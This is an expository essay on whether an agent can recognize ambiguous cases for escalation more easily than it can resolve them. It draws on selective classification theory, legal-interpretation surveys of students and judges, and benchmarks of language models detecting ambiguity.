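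They also bound how often it abstains. If there are N hypotheses and m past examples, with many more than N kinds of case, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of cases on which it abstains is at most

(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The bound on the error rate of a program that always answers is the same, except that ln N replaces N ln 2. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 past rulings and 95 percent confidence, the selective program abstains on at most 7 percent of cases, and the ordinary program is wrong on at most 0.1 percent. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the abstention bound can't in general be improved by more than a constant factor. Their worst case is again a class in which each hypothesis singles out one exceptional item.

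The program may have to abstain on everything if there are infinitely many hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, where the true rule is a straight line between the arcs. An ordinary program that has seen enough points can draw a line that classifies nearly all new ones correctly. But every new point sticks out slightly beyond the points already seen on its arc, so some other line fits all the old points and puts the new one on the wrong side. A program that answers only when it is certain must therefore abstain on every new point. This arrangement is extreme. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that the problem shrinks as the sample grows if the points come from a finite mixture of normal distributions.

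El-Yaniv and Wiener found a way to check whether any two hypotheses that fit the past examples disagree about a new case, without knowing all of those hypotheses. The program adds the new case to the past examples with the label "permitted" and checks whether any hypothesis still fits. It then does the same with the label "forbidden". If both versions have a hypothesis that fits, the program abstains. For rules that draw a straight line, a computer can do each check efficiently with a standard calculation.

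Real rulings contain mistakes, so perhaps no hypothesis fits them all. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, adapt the test to this situation. The program finds the hypothesis with the lowest error rate on the past examples, and then the one with the lowest error rate among those that give the opposite answer on the new case. They call the difference between the two error rates the disbelief index:

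D = (error rate of the best contrary hypothesis) − (error rate of the best hypothesis).

If D is small, the past examples hardly favor one answer over the other, and the program should abstain.

Suppose the agent handling the pre-ordered jacket has 1,000 past rulings, nearly all on orders that arrived within three days. A rule that counts 30 days from payment fits them all. A rule that counts from delivery fits all but two, in which the shop refused a return just after the deadline counted from payment. The jacket can be returned under the second rule but not the first, so D is at most 0.002. The agent should refer the case, even though the request came 15 days after the first rule's deadline.

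The test answers part of the objection that an agent has to search all the reasonable readings before it can call a case clear. If the contrary hypothesis that best fits the past rulings still fits them badly, the others fit no better, so the agent can dismiss them all without examining each one. Wiener and El-Yaniv prove in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015) that comparing the best fit for each answer is equivalent to checking the whole set of hypotheses with low error, even if the set is infinite.

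Recognizing that a case is unclear still takes more computation here than deciding it. The agent needs only the best hypothesis to decide, but it must also search for the best contrary one to know whether it should. El-Yaniv and Wiener warn that finding the best fit exactly may be too hard in practice, and their program approximates it. If an approximate search overlooks the best contrary hypothesis, D comes out too large and a contested case looks clear.

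The mathematical guarantee requires a lot of data. Under it, with high probability, the program agrees with the best hypothesis in the class on every case it answers, though that hypothesis may itself be wrong. The program must abstain whenever D is below a threshold that depends on the number of examples and the flexibility of the class. With 1,000 rulings, 95 percent confidence and a class as simple as straight lines in a plane, the threshold is about 0.9, so the program would abstain on almost every case. It would need more than 200,000 rulings to answer a case where D was 0.08.

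El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore also use D to rank cases, rejecting those with the lowest values first. They tested this on six sets of medical data, with 100 training examples and 200 test examples, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. The usual method rejects the cases closest to the boundary between the two classes. Ranking by D did better on five sets and about equally well on the sixth, the hepatitis set. On the Pima set, the usual method could not get the error rate below 8 percent however many cases it rejected, while the error rate with D fell steadily to zero. The correct answers were diagnoses and outcomes that researchers could look up, so the results do not show how well D would detect disagreement about the meaning of a rule.

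To use the test on a written rule, someone has to specify the hypothesis class. Suppose the shop's programmer had allowed only rules of the form "accept returns up to t days after payment". A rule that accepted the pre-order would need a t of at least 45, so it would conflict with every past refusal between day 31 and day 45. If 80 of the 1,000 rulings were such refusals, D would be 0.08 instead of 0.002. The agent would be much more confident in refusing the pre-order, only because the programmer had not thought to include rules based on delivery.

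The test also needs a measure of fit. Agreement with past rulings is easy to count, but the rule's wording or purpose can also support a reading, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against precedent. A new shop has no past rulings, so every reading in the class fits equally well and D is zero whenever two of them disagree. If the class includes the rain-jacket reading, the agent will refer that return too.

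## How well lawyers and ordinary readers notice ambiguity

An agent that asks 20 people about a case that divides readers evenly will nearly always learn that the case is contested. A judge or a shop manager usually has only her own reading and has to guess whether other competent readers would share it. Legal scholars and psychologists have tested how well people guess this, mostly with American statutes and insurance policies. They have found that people mostly do it poorly, though the results depend a lot on how the researchers asked the question.

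### Asking whether a statute is ambiguous

For *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about statutes and the facts of cases. One case, reproduced in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), involved a federal statute that set a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had 50 milligrams of LSD, but he had sprayed it onto blotter paper, and the drug and paper together weighed five grams. The survey stated both the defendant's reading, which excluded the paper from the weight, and the government's, which included it.

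The researchers measured recognition of ambiguity by asking students in the survey whether the statute was ambiguous, whether both readings were plausible, and whether ordinary readers of English would agree about the best reading. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers to the first two questions but not the third.

Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people asked whether a text is ambiguous check how sure they feel that one reading is better, and that their wishes affect how sure they feel. On their account, a question about ordinary readers makes people think about what others would say. If that is right, a manager who thinks the returns policy is too generous may find it clear that "unused" means never worn, and may admit some doubt only when asked how customers would read the word.

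The bias in the students' answers about plausibility is the more troubling result for escalation, because "are both readings plausible?" is close to the question an agent or a manager has to answer. The survey supplied the rival reading, so the students only had to judge it, but their wishes still influenced their judgment.

Litigation and Trial quotes a comment by Judge Frank Easterbrook, who was surprised that so many first-year students found the LSD statute clear. He said that every judge on the federal appeals court that heard the case, and every Supreme Court justice, thought it ambiguous. They disagreed about what to do next. Some estimated its meaning from the rest of the statute, which set separate penalties for pure and diluted PCP but counted the weight of the whole mixture for all other drugs. This suggested that the weight of the paper carrying the LSD should be included. Others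 looked at the practical effects and voted for the defendant, helped by the rule of lenity or a wish to avoid constitutional questions.

If Easterbrook is right, the LSD case is a very good example of recognition being easier than resolution, because the judges all agreed that the text was unclear but disagreed about the outcome. The judges also knew more of the statute than the students did, and the additional text favored one side, so if anything it should have made the meaning look clearer to them. But this is one judge's description of one case, and the case had reached the Supreme Court because people disagreed about it.

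The blog Litigation and Trial described the result as less surprising, because law school is where people learn to find several meanings in a text, and first-year students had only just started. It also echoed the legal scholar William Eskridge's concern that the survey repeatedly asked which reading was "better". A student could take that to mean which reading would make better law. Some of the bias may therefore come from the survey's wording, although that wouldn't explain why answers to the question about ordinary readers didn't show it.

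### The same bias when people choose a reading

A follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani 2011), surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. This time the survey measured how respondents decided what a law means. One case involved a statute that adds prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offense. The defendant had offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and the Supreme Court had held, by six votes to three, that this counted as using it.

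The students first said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy. (Varying the order of the questions made no difference.) They then had to put that preference aside and say which reading was better. Some chose the reading that best fitted the text's ordinary meaning, others the one that best fitted what its drafters intended, and others the one that ordinary readers would think fitted best. Answers ranged from 1, for one side's reading, to 4, for the other's.

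The published regression gives the average effect of preference on each answer. The table converts that effect into the gap between students who strongly wanted one side to win and those who strongly wanted the other to win, so the largest possible gap is 3.

| Case | "Ordinary meaning" | "Drafters' intent" | "Ordinary readers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether trading a gun is "using" it | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
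| Whether a seller must know that a performer is a minor | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Whether a liar must know that his false statement will reach the government | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Whether "attorney's fee" includes fees for experts | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| All four | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Asking about ordinary readers instead of ordinary meaning reduced the effect of preference by about 60 percent across the four cases. The question about the drafters had almost no effect, so thinking about somebody else is not enough by itself. The students also tended to predict that a court would rule the way they wanted. Farnsworth and colleagues conclude that the external standard has to be realistic, and they suspect that people who imagine a legislator assume the legislator shares their own wishes.

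The two surveys provide some evidence for the claim in Doerfler's *How Clear is “Clear”?* that motivated reasoning threatens a search for the best reading as much as a judgment of clarity. Preferences biased the students in both tasks, and asking about ordinary readers helped in both. The surveys used different scales, so they can't show which task bias affected more. But they do count against the idea that someone too biased to decide a case could still be trusted to notice that it is open.

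It is uncertain how far this applies to experienced lawyers. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* introduces an experiment on whether judges' values affect how they read statutes. According to the summary on Temple Law School's faculty page *David A Hoffman*, the sample included 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Cultural values divided the judges as much as the public on issues such as climate change and legalizing marijuana. But on problems of statutory interpretation, the judges' and lawyers' answers did not vary with their values, while the public's did and the students' did only modestly less.

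That experiment measured resolution too, so it doesn't show that judges are good at spotting unclear statutes. It does suggest that first-year students are a poor guide to how strongly preferences influence judges. The evidence is less favorable on judges' ability to estimate how other people would read a text, which is a separate skill.

### Guessing how many people agree

The students who predicted what ordinary readers would think were less biased, but their predictions may still have been wrong. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) reports an experiment in which people's predictions could be compared with others' actual answers. The experiment measured both whether people recognized that language was unclear and how they decided what it meant.

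Each participant read a short passage about someone who claims on an insurance policy. The outcome depended on a single term. One question was whether a person hurt by sandblasting equipment was injured by "pollution", and another was whether a percussive force that damaged a building counted as "earth movement". Real courts had disagreed on such questions. The participant said whether the insurance covered the claim and then estimated how many of the other participants would give the same answer.

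People divided roughly evenly over whether the claims were covered, but they tended to think most people shared their answer. Psychologists call this false consensus bias. It appeared whichever answer people gave and whichever side the answer helped. Solan and colleagues also gave the same scenarios to judges, who showed the same bias.

When a question is nearly evenly split, a single reader who consults her own view is much worse at recognizing that it is contested than at resolving it, at least by the usual way of scoring. If 55 of 100 people say a claim is covered, 55 have picked the majority's answer. But if all 100 think a large majority agrees with them, all 100 have failed to notice that the case is contested. With a sample of 20 readers, recognition is easier than resolution, because the sample includes other people's answers, which a single reader has to imagine.

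The experiment tested only two terms in four scenarios, and these may have been unusual. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea on a larger scale. They recruited 1,380 native English speakers in the United States and excluded 42 from the analysis. They wrote 46 groups of scenarios covering 25 terms from consumer insurance, and each participant judged three scenarios from different groups.

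In every group, the researchers expected most people to treat one version as covered and another as not covered, and a third version was controversial. For example, Tom's policy covers wind damage, "defined as 'damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph.'" In the first version, a strong wind damages his roof. In the second, his phone startles him while he is working up there in the wind, and he drops a toolbox on the roof. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house, so Tom's coverage depends on whether damage "from" wind includes damage that the wind causes through the water.

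On the controversial scenarios, participants overestimated how many people would agree with them by 15 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 14 to 16). For escalation, the size of this error matters less than whether people gave lower estimates on contested cases than on clear ones. If everyone overestimated agreement by exactly 15 points, a manager could still find the most contested cases by looking for the lowest estimates. But the estimates rose by only about 2 points for every 10 points of real agreement. At that rate, people whose view is shared by 90 percent would give an average estimate less than 8 points higher than people whose view is shared by 50 percent. A single person's estimate would be an even weaker signal, because individual estimates vary around the average.

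Part of this may be perfectly rational. Suppose that a reader knows nothing about other people's answers to a question and thinks that every possible split is equally likely. Her own answer is then a sample of one. The standard calculation for such a sample gives

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3,

so she should expect about 67 people in 100 to agree with her. If the question in fact divides people evenly, she is 17 points too high, and if 90 people agree with her, she is 23 points too low. Waldon and colleagues report something like this pattern. Participants overestimated agreement on the controversial scenarios, and also on the others when they held the minority view, while in some cases where most people did agree they slightly underestimated it.

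Someone who reasons like this makes no logical mistake, but she can't identify unclear cases this way, because she gives the same estimate for every one. To tell contested cases from clear ones, she needs other information, such as how people use the word or whether it has caused disputes before. Solan and colleagues suggest one possible cue, which is how typical the example is. They point out that everyone agrees a table is furniture, but some people would call a lamp a poor example of furniture and others would not call it furniture at all. People agree less about whether something belongs to a category when it is an unusual example. A manager could therefore ask how typical the evening jacket is of unused goods, which may be easier to answer than how many customers would agree with her.

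The researchers also had some trouble recognizing which cases were clear. They expected nearly everyone to say yes to the "covered" scenarios and no to the "not covered" ones, but 89 percent said yes to the first kind and only 72 percent said no to the second. In a few groups of scenarios, including one about identity theft and one about water damage, the answers to all three versions were almost indistinguishable. Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they probably showed some false consensus bias themselves when writing the scenarios. A researcher who labels test cases "clear" or "contested" by intuition is therefore relying on the ability the test is supposed to measure.

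Participants also seemed reluctant to refuse a policyholder's claim even when the policy did not support it. Solan and colleagues had tested for this reluctance by reversing which answer triggered the insurance, and they found no sign of it. The later experiment did not include that reversal, so the reluctance could come from sympathy for policyholders or from something in the scenarios.

### When each side finds the text clear

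Two people can read a rule in opposite ways without either of them noticing that it is unclear. The customer and the shop's manager, for example, may each find it obvious what "unused" means for the evening jacket. If a researcher asked each of them how sure they were, she would record two confident answers, and she would discover the ambiguity only by comparing how they read the rule.

Lawrence Solan called this situation "pernicious ambiguity" in a 2004 article. In a passage quoted in *How Clear is “Clear”?*, he blamed part of the problem on the law having only two labels for a text, plain and ambiguous. He added that "ambiguity" is itself ambiguous, and that people who use the word in different senses often don't notice. Farnsworth and colleagues' results illustrate this, since the answers about the same statutes differed depending on whether ambiguity meant doubt in one reader's mind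 or disagreement among many readers.

Solan and colleagues explain that the problem tends to stay hidden in contracts because the parties may understand their obligations differently from the day they sign and not find out until something goes wrong. If the judge then wrongly decides that the text is clear, she may refuse to hear outside evidence of what the parties meant, which might have corrected her. She may also fail to apply the rule that courts read unclear insurance policies in the policyholder's favor.

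Courts refuse, with good reason, to treat the dispute itself as proof of ambiguity, since a party could then create an ambiguity in any contract just by claiming to have read it differently. Solan and colleagues recommend paying attention to disagreement among people with less to gain. They suggest that judges treat conflicting decisions by earlier courts as evidence that a term is unclear, and that appeal judges treat a colleague's dissent the same way. A judge who follows this advice doesn't need to be good at imagining how others would read the term, because she has a record of what they decided. The advice doesn't help with a new term, though, and many of a shop's contested returns will be the first of their kind.

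A reader's doubts about a text are no more reliable than her confidence. In Waldon and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered "Can't Decide" vastly overestimated how many other people would also be unable to decide. They may have noticed a real problem in the text, or they may have been unsure about insurance. Choi draws this distinction for judges in *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*: a judge can find a text unclear because she lacks the information to choose between its readings, or because the text is indeterminate. If the text is indeterminate, more research into how people use the words won't settle it.

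People asked "how sure are you?" report low confidence in both situations, although only the second requires someone with authority to choose a reading.

Choi tries to measure indeterminacy without asking readers. His method uses a computer to estimate how similar words are in meaning from how they occur in large collections of text. If the estimates leave it open whether the word in a statute covers the thing in dispute, this suggests that the text is indeterminate. He found that legal texts in real cases often are. This suggests that unclear texts are common, at least in cases that end in litigation, but it doesn't measure how well anyone recognizes them. The estimates also varied substantially between collections, even large and reputable ones, so a shop that used the method to check its manager's flags might get different results depending on which collection it chose.

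### Feeling that something is wrong

In all these experiments, people give an opinion about a text, but some psychologists think that people detect more than they report. Wim De Neys and others have found that people who answer a reasoning problem wrongly are often slower or less confident than when they answer a similar problem without a trap, as if they had sensed a conflict but not resolved it. If the same thing happens when people read rules, it would be a clear case of recognizing ambiguity without resolving it.

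The best-known problem is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, compared this problem with an easy version that states the price of one of the items. People who answered 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version.

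Other evidence points the other way. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016), in *The Time Course of Conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test*, recorded how people moved a computer mouse while they chose among answers to problems of this type. People who chose the right answer had first been drawn towards the tempting wrong one, but those who chose the wrong answer showed no pull towards the right one. This is compatible with the earlier evidence if people can feel uneasy about an answer without leaning towards another. But then the unease is vague, and whoever receives the referral learns only that something might be wrong.

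These problems also differ from an unclear rule. Anyone who says 10 cents can discover her mistake from the problem itself by adding up the prices, because the wording conflicts with her answer. In the cotton contract from *Raffles*, a reader who knew of only one ship called *Peerless* had no conflict to sense. The pre-ordered jacket is between the two. A clerk who refuses the return might feel uneasy on seeing that the parcel arrived five days ago, even before it occurs to her that "purchase" could mean delivery. That would be worth testing, since a slight drop in confidence could help rank cases even if her confidence remained high throughout.

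### Whether it is enough to see the rival reading

The results may be mixed because people easily recognize an ambiguity when shown the rival reading, but miss it when they aren't. Solan and colleagues say this about most ambiguity. For example, "Visiting relatives can be annoying" can mean that relatives who visit are annoying or that going to see them is. A reader may notice only one meaning at first, but she easily sees the other once somebody mentions it. They do not test this observation.

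Their own experiment shows that the explanation can't be complete, and so do the surveys of law students.

| Evidence | What people judged | Was the rival answer in front of them? | Did they recognize the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students on the LSD statute | recognition | yes, both readings in full | many did not |
| Judges on the LSD statute | both | yes, with arguments from both sides | all did, by Easterbrook's account |
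| Solan and colleagues' insurance scenarios | both | yes, as a choice of answers | poorly |
| Waldon and colleagues' insurance scenarios | both | yes, as a choice of answers | poorly |

Seeing the rival answer was not enough to prevent errors. These studies can't show whether it is necessary for avoiding them, because none of them withheld it. The insurance scenarios asked a yes-or-no question, which implies that someone might give the other answer, and the statutes came with both sides' positions. Readers therefore made errors when judging an ambiguity that someone had already pointed out, which ought to be the easier task. A reader who has to find the rival reading herself would presumably miss more.

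The kind of ambiguity seems to matter. With "Visiting relatives can be annoying", seeing the second meaning and accepting it as possible are nearly the same act, because the grammar allows both meanings and the reader has no stake in either. When the question is whether sandblasting is "pollution", the reader can see that someone might say yes, but she thinks that person would be stretching the word, and she misjudges how many people would do so. So premise 2 of the argument for escalation offers little protection when the doubt concerns the edge of a category, because the reader judges the rival reading with the same intuitions that made her prefer the first.

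The judges in the LSD case had evidence that competent people took the other reading seriously, and the students did not. Lawyers had argued for that reading at length, and the judges could see how their colleagues intended to vote. The judges also had years of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the evidence or the training made the difference. Such evidence isn't always enough, as the courts in Garner's sequence show.

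An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving three groups of readers the same returns, some contested and some clear. The first group would see only the request and the policy. The second would also see a rival reading, and the third would see the rival reading and a note that another manager had ruled that way. If the second group missed far fewer ambiguities than the first, the main difficulty would be thinking of the rival reading, and a program that proposed readings would help. If only the third group missed fewer, readers would be underrating rival readings they could already see, and the shop would do better to collect independent rulings from several people. The clear returns would show how many false alarms each kind of help produces. For example, a note that someone disagreed might persuade readers to flag the rain jacket too.

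## How language models compare at spotting and settling ambiguity

Experiments of this kind are easier to run on a language model than on people. A person who has seen a hint can't forget it, but a model can answer the same question with and without the hint, and neither answer affects the other.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, ran what they describe as the first test of whether language models can recognize ambiguity and separate the possible meanings. They collected 1,645 pairs of English sentences. In about a third of the pairs, an ambiguity affected whether the first sentence supported or contradicted the second. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each has another spouse. The researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that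 there was an ambiguity and asked it to write out the meanings. Human judges accepted its answers for 32 percent of the pairs they checked, compared with about 90 percent for the meanings that linguistics students and the researchers had written for the dataset. So GPT-4 did badly at writing out the meanings even when it didn't have to notice the ambiguity itself.

People did well at the easier task of judging meanings that someone else had written, accepting 97 percent of the genuine ones. This supports Solan and colleagues' remark that readers easily see a second meaning once somebody mentions it. But the participants also accepted 47 percent of the decoys, which were paraphrases that the researchers had distorted slightly by translating them into Yoruba and back. Some decoys may have kept the original meaning, but people still seem to accept rival readings rather freely when nothing depends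 on them.

### Naming the person or saying "ambiguous"

Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORRECT-DETECT*, tested spotting and settling ambiguity on the same kind of sentence. They used an existing set in which each sentence mentions two people and then refers to one of them with a pronoun. The pronoun's meaning is clear in 962 sentences and ambiguous in 968. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question," "he" is almost certainly Matthew, since people send emails to ask questions. In another sentence, a sister-in-law texts Amanda because "she" will soon move abroad. The sister-in-law may be announcing her own move or writing about Amanda's. A good reader would name Matthew in the first case and decline to name anyone in the second.

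The researchers gave each sentence to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with several different prompts. One was a plain question, such as "Who wanted to ask a question?" Another told the model to answer "Ambiguous" if it found the question ambiguous. A third began "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved", which presupposes that there is an ambiguity. They also tried two of the prompts on o3, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before it answers.

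| Reader and instruction | Ambiguous sentences flagged | Clear sentences given the right name | Clear sentences flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 3.72% | 90.33% | at most 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, offered "Ambiguous" | 5.54% | 86.17% | 4–14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to think step by step | 75.17% | 42.90% | 47–57% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 22.86% | 87.70% | at most 12% |
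| GPT-4o, offered "Ambiguous" | 83.37% | 41.93% | 46–58% |
| GPT-4o, "Wait" wording | 99.55% | 5.23% | 82–95% |
| o3, offered "Ambiguous" | 73.17% | 41.55% | at most 58% |
| People, "probably" counted in their favor | 78.47% | 76.77% | – |
| People, only "definitely" counted as an answer | 78.47% | 50.94% | 26–49% |

The first three columns come from Shore and colleagues. They do not separately report how often each model called a clear sentence ambiguous, because their accuracy figure counts those errors together with wrong names. The last column gives a rough range for that rate. GPT-4o, for example, failed to give the right name for 12 percent of the clear sentences when it got the plain question, and for 58 percent when it could also answer "Ambiguous". If it gave wrong names for no more than 12 percent in the second case, it called at least 46 percent of the clear sentences ambiguous.

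The people's scores are not directly comparable with the models' because the people took a different test. They seem to do far better than any model, scoring above 75 percent on both measures, but they chose among five answers, such as "definitely Matthew", "probably Matthew" and "mostly ambiguous". "Probably Matthew" counted as naming the right person when the sentence was clear, and "probably Amanda" counted as detecting the ambiguity when it was not. Someone who always answered "probably", and leaned toward the right person on the clear sentences, would score 100 percent on both measures without distinguishing clear sentences from ambiguous ones.

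A stricter comparison counts only "definitely" as an answer and any other response as a flag. People then flag 78 percent of the ambiguous sentences and confidently name the right person in 51 percent of the clear ones. GPT-4o flags slightly more of the ambiguous sentences but names the right person in 42 percent of the clear ones, so people are probably still better, though no longer far ahead. Shore and colleagues also acknowledge that the "unambiguous" sentences only lean towards one person, so some hesitation over them is justified.

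### Missing ability or a moving threshold

Shore and colleagues conclude that the models can resolve pronouns and can detect ambiguity, but can't do both at once. No instruction they tried produced high scores on both measures.

The results can be explained by how well a model tells ambiguous sentences from clear ones, or by how readily it calls a sentence ambiguous. Suppose a model has some degree of doubt about each sentence and says "ambiguous" when the doubt exceeds a threshold. An instruction that mentions ambiguity lowers the threshold, so the model flags more sentences, both ambiguous and clear. If every ambiguous sentence raised more doubt than every clear one, some threshold would separate them perfectly, and there would be no trade-off between catching ambiguous sentences and wrongly flagging clear ones. A trade-off therefore means that some clear sentences raise at least as much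 doubt as some ambiguous ones, which is a limit on the model's ability. Where a model falls on the trade-off depends on its threshold, which is little evidence of its ability.

Most of the difference in GPT-4o's results between instructions seems to come from how readily it flags a sentence as ambiguous. When it can answer "Ambiguous", it flags 83 percent of the ambiguous sentences and roughly half of the clear ones, so it can partly tell them apart. With the "Wait" wording, it flags nearly every sentence, so its 99.55 percent score is not evidence that it can spot ambiguity.

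Llama's results are harder to explain by the threshold alone. When it was only offered the word "Ambiguous", it flagged about 6 percent of the ambiguous sentences and, on the estimate above, between 4 and 14 percent of the clear ones, so there is no sign that it could tell them apart. When it had to consider each person in turn before answering, it flagged 75 percent of the ambiguous sentences and about half of the clear ones. Working through the candidates seems to have made it better at distinguishing the two kinds of sentence, as well as more likely to flag either.

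A shop could ask its model whether a request is ambiguous and then ask it to decide the requests it judged clear, but this would not remove the problem. Shore and colleagues mention that using several rounds might mask the trade-off. GPT-4o would presumably name the right person in most of the clear sentences it kept, but it would already have sent about half of the clear sentences to the manager. If contested cases were as rare as the earlier examples assumed, nearly everything the manager received would be clear.

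The threshold also doesn't carry over from one kind of ambiguity to another. Shore and colleagues gave the same two models 62 ambiguous and 62 unambiguous items from Liu and colleagues' dataset. When offered the word "Ambiguous", GPT-4o had flagged 83 percent of the ambiguous pronouns. With the same approach, it flagged none of the ambiguous items from this dataset, although it answered 74 percent of the unambiguous ones correctly. The sample is small, but the difference is very large. A shop that adjusted its instructions until an agent flagged the right number of doubtful dates couldn't assume that the agent would also flag the right number of doubtful uses of "unused".

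The experiment compares spotting hard cases with deciding easy ones, so the gap between 4 percent and 90 percent doesn't show that the models are better at settling ambiguity than at spotting it. The 90 percent is Llama's accuracy on sentences with an agreed answer. Nobody scored the names that the models gave for the ambiguous sentences, because those sentences have no right answer.

### Labeling a question ambiguous and asking about it

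The plain question gave Llama no reason to mention ambiguity, so its 3.72 percent may partly reflect a failure to report ambiguity rather than a failure to detect it. Su and Cardie (2026) test the two separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They used 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA collection, of which human annotators had labeled 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. One ambiguous example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions in one test, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

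Eight of the ten models correctly labeled between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. When asked to answer the same questions, seven models answered more than 95 percent of them, and no model asked for clarification on more than 5 percent. Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognize ambiguity but rarely reveal it, and they suggest that training rewards answering more than asking for clarification.

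Testing whether models recognize ambiguity also requires checking how they label unambiguous questions. The table shows how often six of the models called a question ambiguous without background documents. The rewritten questions are more specific versions of the ambiguous ones, such as a question with the particular film of *Annie* specified. The last column shows how often the model asked for clarification when it had to answer an ambiguous question.

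| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Unambiguous questions called ambiguous | Rewritten questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions met with a request to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 4.9% |
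| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% | 1.9% |

(The text of the paper calls the two Claude models version 3.5, but one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from Alibaba, labeled 70 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68 percent of the unambiguous ones, which is little evidence that it can recognize ambiguity. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, the ten models were right 51 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet did best.

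The rewritten questions provide another test, because a model that had noticed a particular ambiguity should stop objecting once someone removes it. GPT-4o objected to 80 percent of the original questions and 65 percent of the rewritten ones. Some of these objections may be fair, since a question can have an interpretation that the annotators overlooked, and the models' instructions defined ambiguity broadly, to include any question that could refer to different times or contexts. But the annotators would have had to overlook many interpretations to explain most of the objections.

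The models label questions ambiguous more often than they request clarification, but it is less clear that they can detect ambiguity. GPT-4o labeled most of the clear questions ambiguous too, and it didn't request clarification on any of those either. Claude Haiku requested clarification most often, but it did so on 4.9 percent of the ambiguous questions and 5.4 percent of the unambiguous ones. If a developer trained Qwen2.5-14B to request clarification whenever it would have labeled a question ambiguous, users would have to answer many unnecessary questions.

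Su and Cardie asked the models to answer, which also discouraged requests for clarification. A shop assistant told to answer customers' questions might guess which *Annie* a customer means instead of asking.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages usually made them less likely to call a question ambiguous, whether it was or not. GPT-4o went from calling 80 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous to 62 percent, and from 62 to 36 percent of the unambiguous ones. It became somewhat better at telling them apart, but it also missed nearly twice as many of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, instead of using them to look for several. That would be worrying for a shop, because its agent would normally be given the returns policy and the customer's order.

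The models also tended to notice different ambiguities than people did. When they correctly called a question ambiguous, they often explained that two people or works shared a name. They seldom explained that the question left its scope open, an explanation people gave much more often. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battlefield. Doubts about a rule are often about scope, so this is one of the less encouraging details for escalation.

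### Signals inside the model

A model may have information about ambiguity that doesn't appear in its answer. In one of Shore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o sometimes added an unrequested explanation, and it did this slightly more often for ambiguous sentences. On the clear sentences, its answers were right 30 percent of the time when it explained them and 45 percent when it didn't. This is a little like the lower confidence of people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

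Researchers can also look for such information directly. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in a series of steps called layers. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the text ambiguous if the total is high enough.

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared probes with the models' own answers. They started with sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person could have the telescope, and changed a few words at a time. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, while replacing it with "dress" practically removes it, because people don't use a dress to see. They asked four small models, each with about seven billion parameters, whether the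 sentences were ambiguous. On the sentences with ambiguous grammar, the models were right between 36 and 53 percent of the time. Google's Gemma scored highest, but it answered yes almost every time.

Probes on the activations of Llama 3 and Gemma did much better. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, they classified at least 90 percent of the sentences correctly from the fifth layer on. At the position from which the models generate their answers, they reached 85 to 90 percent in the later layers. The activations there therefore contained information separating the two kinds of sentence, which the models could in principle have used, but their answers did not reflect it.

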